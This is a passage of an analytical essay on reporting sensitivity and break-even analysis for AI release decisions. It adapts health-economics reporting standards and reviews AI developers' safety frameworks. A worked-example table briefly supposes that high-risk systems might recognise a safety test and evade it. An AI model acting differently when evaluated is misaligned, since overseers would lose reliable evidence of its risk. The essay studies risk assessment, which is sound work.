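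Crossing the Critical threshold did not stop the release of Astra either. The decision then depended on whether the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI judged that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Part of the evidence was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The remaining 8.5% is not an exposure multiplier, since OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring, and a set of jailbreaks is not a sample of real attackers. But comparing it with the 1.5% calculated for Mythos Preview gives an idea of what an audit would have to measure. To bring 8.5% down to 1.5%, the other safeguards would have to stop about five out of every six requests that got past the refusals. A model more capable than Mythos Preview would need an even lower multiplier.

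## Reporting the sensitivity analysis

Suppose the company explains its choice in one sentence: "Full release had a higher expected value than withholding, and the result was robust to sensitivity analysis." This could be true if the analysts compared only those two options, varied each input by 10% on its own, and found that no single change reversed the choice. But readers would not learn that an adverse change of 12% in any one input would reverse it, that the company could have vetted its users, or that an available test would have been worth far more than choosing at once.

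The phrase "sensitivity analysis" is uninformative because it covers such different tests. *Policy models for preventative interventions in cardiometabolic diseases*, a review of models of heart disease, diabetes and related conditions, found a sensitivity analysis in every study it included. Only half of the studies (16) both tried alternative values and drew all the uncertain inputs from distributions, while the rest did one or the other. *Threshold analysis in guideline development* treats a recommendation as robust if plausible changes in the evidence would not alter it. Readers can check a claim of robustness in this sense if they have each break-even value and the range of values consistent with the evidence.

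### What the existing guidance covers

Health economists have written detailed standards for reporting this kind of analysis. Husereau, Drummond and colleagues (2022), in *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement*, give a 28-item checklist for studies that compare the costs and consequences of health interventions. They want readers to be able to understand, interpret and replicate a published evaluation. Under item 22, for example, studies should report the value, range and reference for every input, along with any assumptions about its distribution.

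Briggs and colleagues wrote their 2012 guidance for a joint task force of ISPOR and SMDM, professional societies for health economics and medical decision making. They argue that a model is valuable both for its point estimate and for responsibly reporting uncertainty about the result and the decision that depends on it. For analyses that sample all the inputs at once, they recommend reporting the expected value of perfect information alongside acceptability curves, which show how often each option is best.

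Neither document was written for AI, and none of the 28 CHEERS items mentions a break-even value, the option that becomes preferred beyond it, or the conditions for reopening a decision. The table combines the existing guidance with the additional items a close release decision needs.

| What to report | Error that leaving it out can hide | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The options, and why the company chose them | The best option is missing | CHEERS item 7 |
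| The base case, with a source for each input | A guess looks like a measurement | CHEERS item 22 |
| The value gap over the best rival | The lead is only over a weak rival | Added; CHEERS item 23 covers average results |
| Each input's range, and the reason for it | The range stops just short of a reversal | CHEERS item 22 for the range; the reason is added |
| Each input's break-even value | The estimate is almost at the point of reversal | Added, from threshold analysis |
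| The option that takes over there | Readers think the alternative is withholding when it is vetted access | Added, from threshold analysis |
| Tests that change several inputs together | Small errors reverse the choice in combination | ISPOR–SMDM; CHEERS items 20 and 24 leave the method open |
| The value of further information | A test would be worth more than its cost | ISPOR–SMDM |
| The conditions that would reopen the decision | The company keeps to a choice after the reasons for it have gone | Added |

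Several other CHEERS items matter for a release. Item 8 covers the perspective of the analysis, which determines whether the loss of 990 includes harm to the public or only to the company. Item 13 covers whose values the utilities represent and how the analysts obtained them. Items 27 and 28 cover funding and conflicts of interest. A company that assesses its own product always has a conflict, so it helps to name the people who supplied the estimates and say whether they gain from a release.

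The report should also state which inputs the analysts varied together. In *Cost-effectiveness of an integrated lifestyle intervention for obesity in southern Italy*, the analysts varied the difference in quality of life between obesity and maintained weight loss. Varying the two values separately would have produced cases in which losing weight made life worse. Their ranges were either 95% confidence intervals or plus or minus 20%. Readers need to know which, because confidence intervals reflect data and the 20% range is a rule of thumb.

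A complete checklist doesn't make an analysis good, because an input can have a stated source, a stated range and a break-even value and still be badly wrong. Husereau and colleagues strongly discourage people from using CHEERS to score studies, since nobody has validated a scoring system for it. They cite a sample of 50 articles that referred to the original 2013 checklist, only 42% of which used it appropriately. They also advise writing "not reported" instead of leaving an item blank. This convention would suit release decisions, because a reader who might overlook a missing row would see "Joint tests: not reported".

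### A completed report

In this example, the company holds the wide belief, which gives its system a 20% chance of being high-risk. The incident probability is 4.1% if the system is high-risk and 0.1% otherwise. The company can release the system fully, give access to vetted users, withhold it or test it first. The test costs 1, and the company would release the system if the test clears it and withhold it if the test flags it. Waiting without a test is not an option because only the test would reveal the risk. The decision, sources and ranges are invented.

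| Input | Base case and source | Range and reason | Where full release loses to another immediate option | Where testing first stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system is high-risk | 20%, average of five experts | 10% to 40%, lowest and highest expert | 21.1% (vetted access) | 6.6% (full release) or 63.4% (withholding) |
| Incident probability if high-risk | 4.1%, chain of stage estimates | 2% to 8%, experts' ranges | 4.3% (vetted access) | 1.96% (full release) or 28% (withholding) |
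| Incident probability if low-risk | 0.1%, chain of stage estimates | 0.05% to 0.2%, experts' ranges | 0.15% (vetted access) | 0.76% (vetted access) |
| Loss from an incident | 990, managers' answers about acceptable risk | 500 to 2,000, spread of their answers | 1,038 (vetted access) | 473 (full release) or 4,146 (withholding) |
| Benefit of full release | 10, forecast of use | 5 to 20, errors in past forecasts | 9.60 (vetted access) | 4.24 (vetted access) or 25.3 (full release) |
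| Benefit of vetted access | 1.5, judgement only | 1 to 3, judgement only | 1.89 (vetted access) | 5.76 (vetted access) |
| Risk of vetted access as a share of full release | 10%, judgement only | 2% to 30%, judgement only | 5.6% (vetted access) | Never |
| Share of high-risk systems that the test flags | 90%, trials on reference systems | 45% to 95%, in case half of them recognize the test | No effect | 28% (full release) |
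| Share of low-risk systems that the test clears | 90%, trials on reference systems | 80% to 95%, sampling error | No effect | 36% (full release) |

The written finding goes with the table:

> The company will test the system before deciding. Testing first has an expected value of 4.86 after its cost, compared with 1.00 for full release now, 0.61 for vetted access and 0 for withholding. Without the test, full release would lead vetted access by only 0.39. It would lose that lead if the chance that the system is high-risk were 21.1% instead of 20%, or if the average incident probability and the loss were both 2.4% higher than estimated, and the evidence can't rule out errors of this size. The choice to test is more robust. Changing any single input within its range doesn't reverse it, but some pairs of extreme values do. Full release now would be better with a benefit of 20 and a loss of 500,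 and withholding would be better with a benefit of 5 and a loss of 2,000. Knowing the incident probability exactly would be worth 6.2. The test provides 4.86 of this before its cost, so it is worth running if it costs less than that. Before the test, the company will reconsider if new evidence moves the chance that the system is high-risk below 6.6% or above 63.4%. After a clear result and a release, it will reconsider if it sees anything about ten times as likely from a high-risk system as from a low-risk one.

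In the table's fourth column, every break-even value lies inside the range for its input, so the evidence doesn't settle which immediate option is best. The comparison in the last column is firmer because every break-even value lies outside its range. However, two are only just outside: a loss of 473, where the range starts at 500, and an incident probability of 1.96%, where the range starts at 2%. This comparison therefore depends on where those two ranges start.

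The last condition in the finding comes from Bayes' rule. A clear result lowers the chance that the system is high-risk to 2.7%, and vetted access becomes better than full release when that chance reaches 21.1%. Raising the chance from 2.7% to 21.1% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by 9.6. If the company decides in advance which observations would be that strong, its staff don't have to argue about what they mean once the product has customers.

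Compared with this report, the one-sentence version leaves out the weakness of the test and also recommends the wrong action. The company could release the system because release beats withholding by 1.00, without learning that another option was worth 3.86 more than release.

### Rounding

Reporting the incident probability as "about 1%" omits information that a close decision depends on. When the only options are full release and withholding, estimates of 0.9% and 1.1% lead to opposite choices, but both round to 1%. Putting the rounded figure into the formula gives a gap of exactly zero.

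One decimal place is also too few when vetted access is an option, because the estimate (0.90%) and the break-even value (0.94%) both round to 0.9%.

The report needs enough digits to distinguish the estimate from its break-even value. Printing 0.90% alone would imply more precision than anyone has, so the report should include the range, as in "0.90%, with a range from 0.5% to 1.7%". That range comes from varying the chance of a high-risk system between 10% and 40%. Rounding the estimate doesn't express the uncertainty, because a reader can't tell whether "about 1%" means between 0.95% and 1.05% or somewhere below 5%.

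Rounding before the calculation can cause larger errors than rounding the result. If someone had rounded each of the five stage estimates behind the 0.9% to the nearest ten percentage points, the product of the original estimates could be anywhere from 0.44% to 1.67%. Analysts should calculate with the original figures and round only the figures they report.

### Utilities that readers dispute

Readers may accept every probability in the report and still reject the loss of 990. A single recommendation would then be of little use to them. The company can instead report the loss ratios at which the choice reverses. The company's own ratio is 990/10, or 99.

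| Reader's loss ratio | Highest incident probability at which that reader would prefer release to withholding | Best immediate option | Best option if the test is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 47 | Above 2.1% | Full release | Full release |
| 47 to 104 | 0.95% to 2.1% | Full release | Test first |
| 104 to 167 | 0.60% to 0.95% | Vetted access | Test first |
| 167 to 415 | 0.24% to 0.60% | Withhold | Test first |
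| Above 415 | Below 0.24% | Withhold | Withhold |

The second column is for readers who have no loss ratio in mind but can say how much risk they would accept. The table fixes the benefit of full release at 10, the benefit of vetted access at 1.5 and the cost of the test at 1, so a reader who disputes any of these values has to recalculate the table.

A regulator with a loss ratio of 300 and a company with one of 99 would choose differently if they had to decide today, but both would test first. They can therefore agree on the next step without agreeing on how bad an incident would be, though they would still have to settle what to do if the test is unavailable.

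Briggs and colleagues recommend acceptability curves for a similar dispute in medicine, where payers differ over how much to spend on a given gain in health. The curve shows how often each option is best at each level of spending. For a release, the horizontal axis could be the loss ratio. Under the wide belief, though, full release beats withholding in 80% of draws at every loss ratio from 24 to 998. The expected values of these two options cross at 110, where the curve is flat, so the curve would need a marker at each ratio where the option with the highest expected value changes.

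### Fixing the ranges and the rule in advance

An analyst who has already seen the results can choose a range that gives the answer they want. Widening the ranges from 10% to 12% changes the choice between full release and withholding from "robust" to sensitive, and either range could pass as conventional. The experts should therefore give their estimates and ranges before anyone calculates the break-even values, and the company should record the date they gave them.

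Under CHEERS item 4, analysts report whether they wrote a plan and where readers can find it. In AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows international standards in placing the choice of criteria for acceptable risk in the first stage of risk management, before anyone identifies or analyses particular risks.

The decision rule needs the same protection. *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (Hopkins, 2025) proposes a scoring method for researchers deciding whether to recommend a treatment or training programme. The method gives each possible size of effect points, from 1 at the threshold of a small effect to 9 at the threshold of an extremely large one. The analyst multiplies the points for harm by a factor that reflects aversion to loss, then multiplies all the points by their probabilities, adds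 up the results, and compares the total with the smallest net benefit that would matter.

Hopkins illustrates the method with an estimated effect of 0.40 and a standard error of 0.485, on a scale where 0.2 is the threshold for a small effect. Under his rules, the possible benefits contribute about 2.17 points and the possible harms about 0.30 before weighting. If harm counts five times as much as benefit, the score is about 0.64. A user who requires only a positive score would recommend the treatment, but one who requires at least 1 point would not, so someone who chose the requirement after seeing the score could reach either conclusion.

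Hopkins requires users to test how their subjective inputs affect the decision, and a break-even factor reports the result in one number. If the rule requires a positive score, the recommendation changes when harm counts 7.1 times as much as benefit, and if it requires at least 1 point, the recommendation changes at 3.8 times. Hopkins says that nobody has yet validated the framework empirically and that the point values come from his own reasoning instead of surveys, so these break-even factors are more useful to a reader than the score.

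Analysts should be free to change a planned sensitivity analysis if they find that the plan was a mistake. *Strategies to identify individuals with monogenic diabetes* reports dropping a planned probabilistic analysis because the health economists thought it would mislead readers by leaving out important uncertainty about the model's structure. They ran wide-ranging one-way and threshold analyses instead.

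Other economists would object to the substitution. *How Useful Are Early Economic Models?* criticizes a set of early models for varying only one or two inputs at a time instead of using the probabilistic and value-of-information analyses that the literature uniformly recommends. The modellers had defended themselves by saying that much of their uncertainty was hard to express as a distribution.

Both sides have a point, but omitting the joint analysis is riskier in a near tie because errors of a few percent in two inputs can reverse the decision. A company that doubts its model's structure can run the joint analysis under each structure it considers plausible and report all the results. If it changes its analysis plan, readers need the original plan, the reason for the change and, where possible, the results under both plans.

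### What AI developers report now

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers part of such a report. Developers that sign it agree to explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions are close to break-even values expressed in words. A reader can't check a condition such as "if safeguards prove weaker than our tests suggest" without knowing how much weaker. If the condition were "if more than 1.5% of risky requests get through", an outside evaluator could test it.

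Companies have given few numbers of this kind in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. None of the 12 companies expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity.

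Some frameworks gave a severity threshold but no probability. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI set a threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. These figures alone can't show when a release would be unacceptable. Suppose a release is worth $2 billion and an incident would cost $200 billion. The break-even probability is then about 1%, but a reader of OpenAI's framework could not tell whether the company would accept a risk of 0.1%, 1% or 5%.

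Measurable capability thresholds were also rare. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on them, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. One exception was OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself, which a model reaches if a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A developer could report its distance from such a threshold. For example, if progress were 4.5 times as fast as in 2024, it would have to speed up by about another 11% to reach the threshold.

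No framework set a strict numerical standard for safeguards, such as Stelling and colleagues' example, "jailbreak success rate must be <1%". Similarly, OpenAI published a 91.5% refusal rate for Astra but not the rate at which it would have delayed the release. A reader would need that threshold to judge how much the 91.5% figure contributed to the decision.

Low scores don't prove that the companies decide badly, because Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, which may be better or worse than practice, and scored them against an approach to risk management that their own organization, SaferAI, had helped develop. The companies may also give few numbers because few methods exist for producing them. A company that adopted the best practice found among the 12 would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas assessed. It would score 75% on governance,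 where companies can borrow from other industries.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable correction from a lowered standard unless the company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them. They have the same difficulty with a revised range or break-even value.

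Companies have a reason to stay vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to stop at a 1% risk can violate its framework more easily than one that promises to take "appropriate" measures. Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring every developer to report break-even values, so that reporting precisely doesn't expose a company to more legal risk than its competitors.
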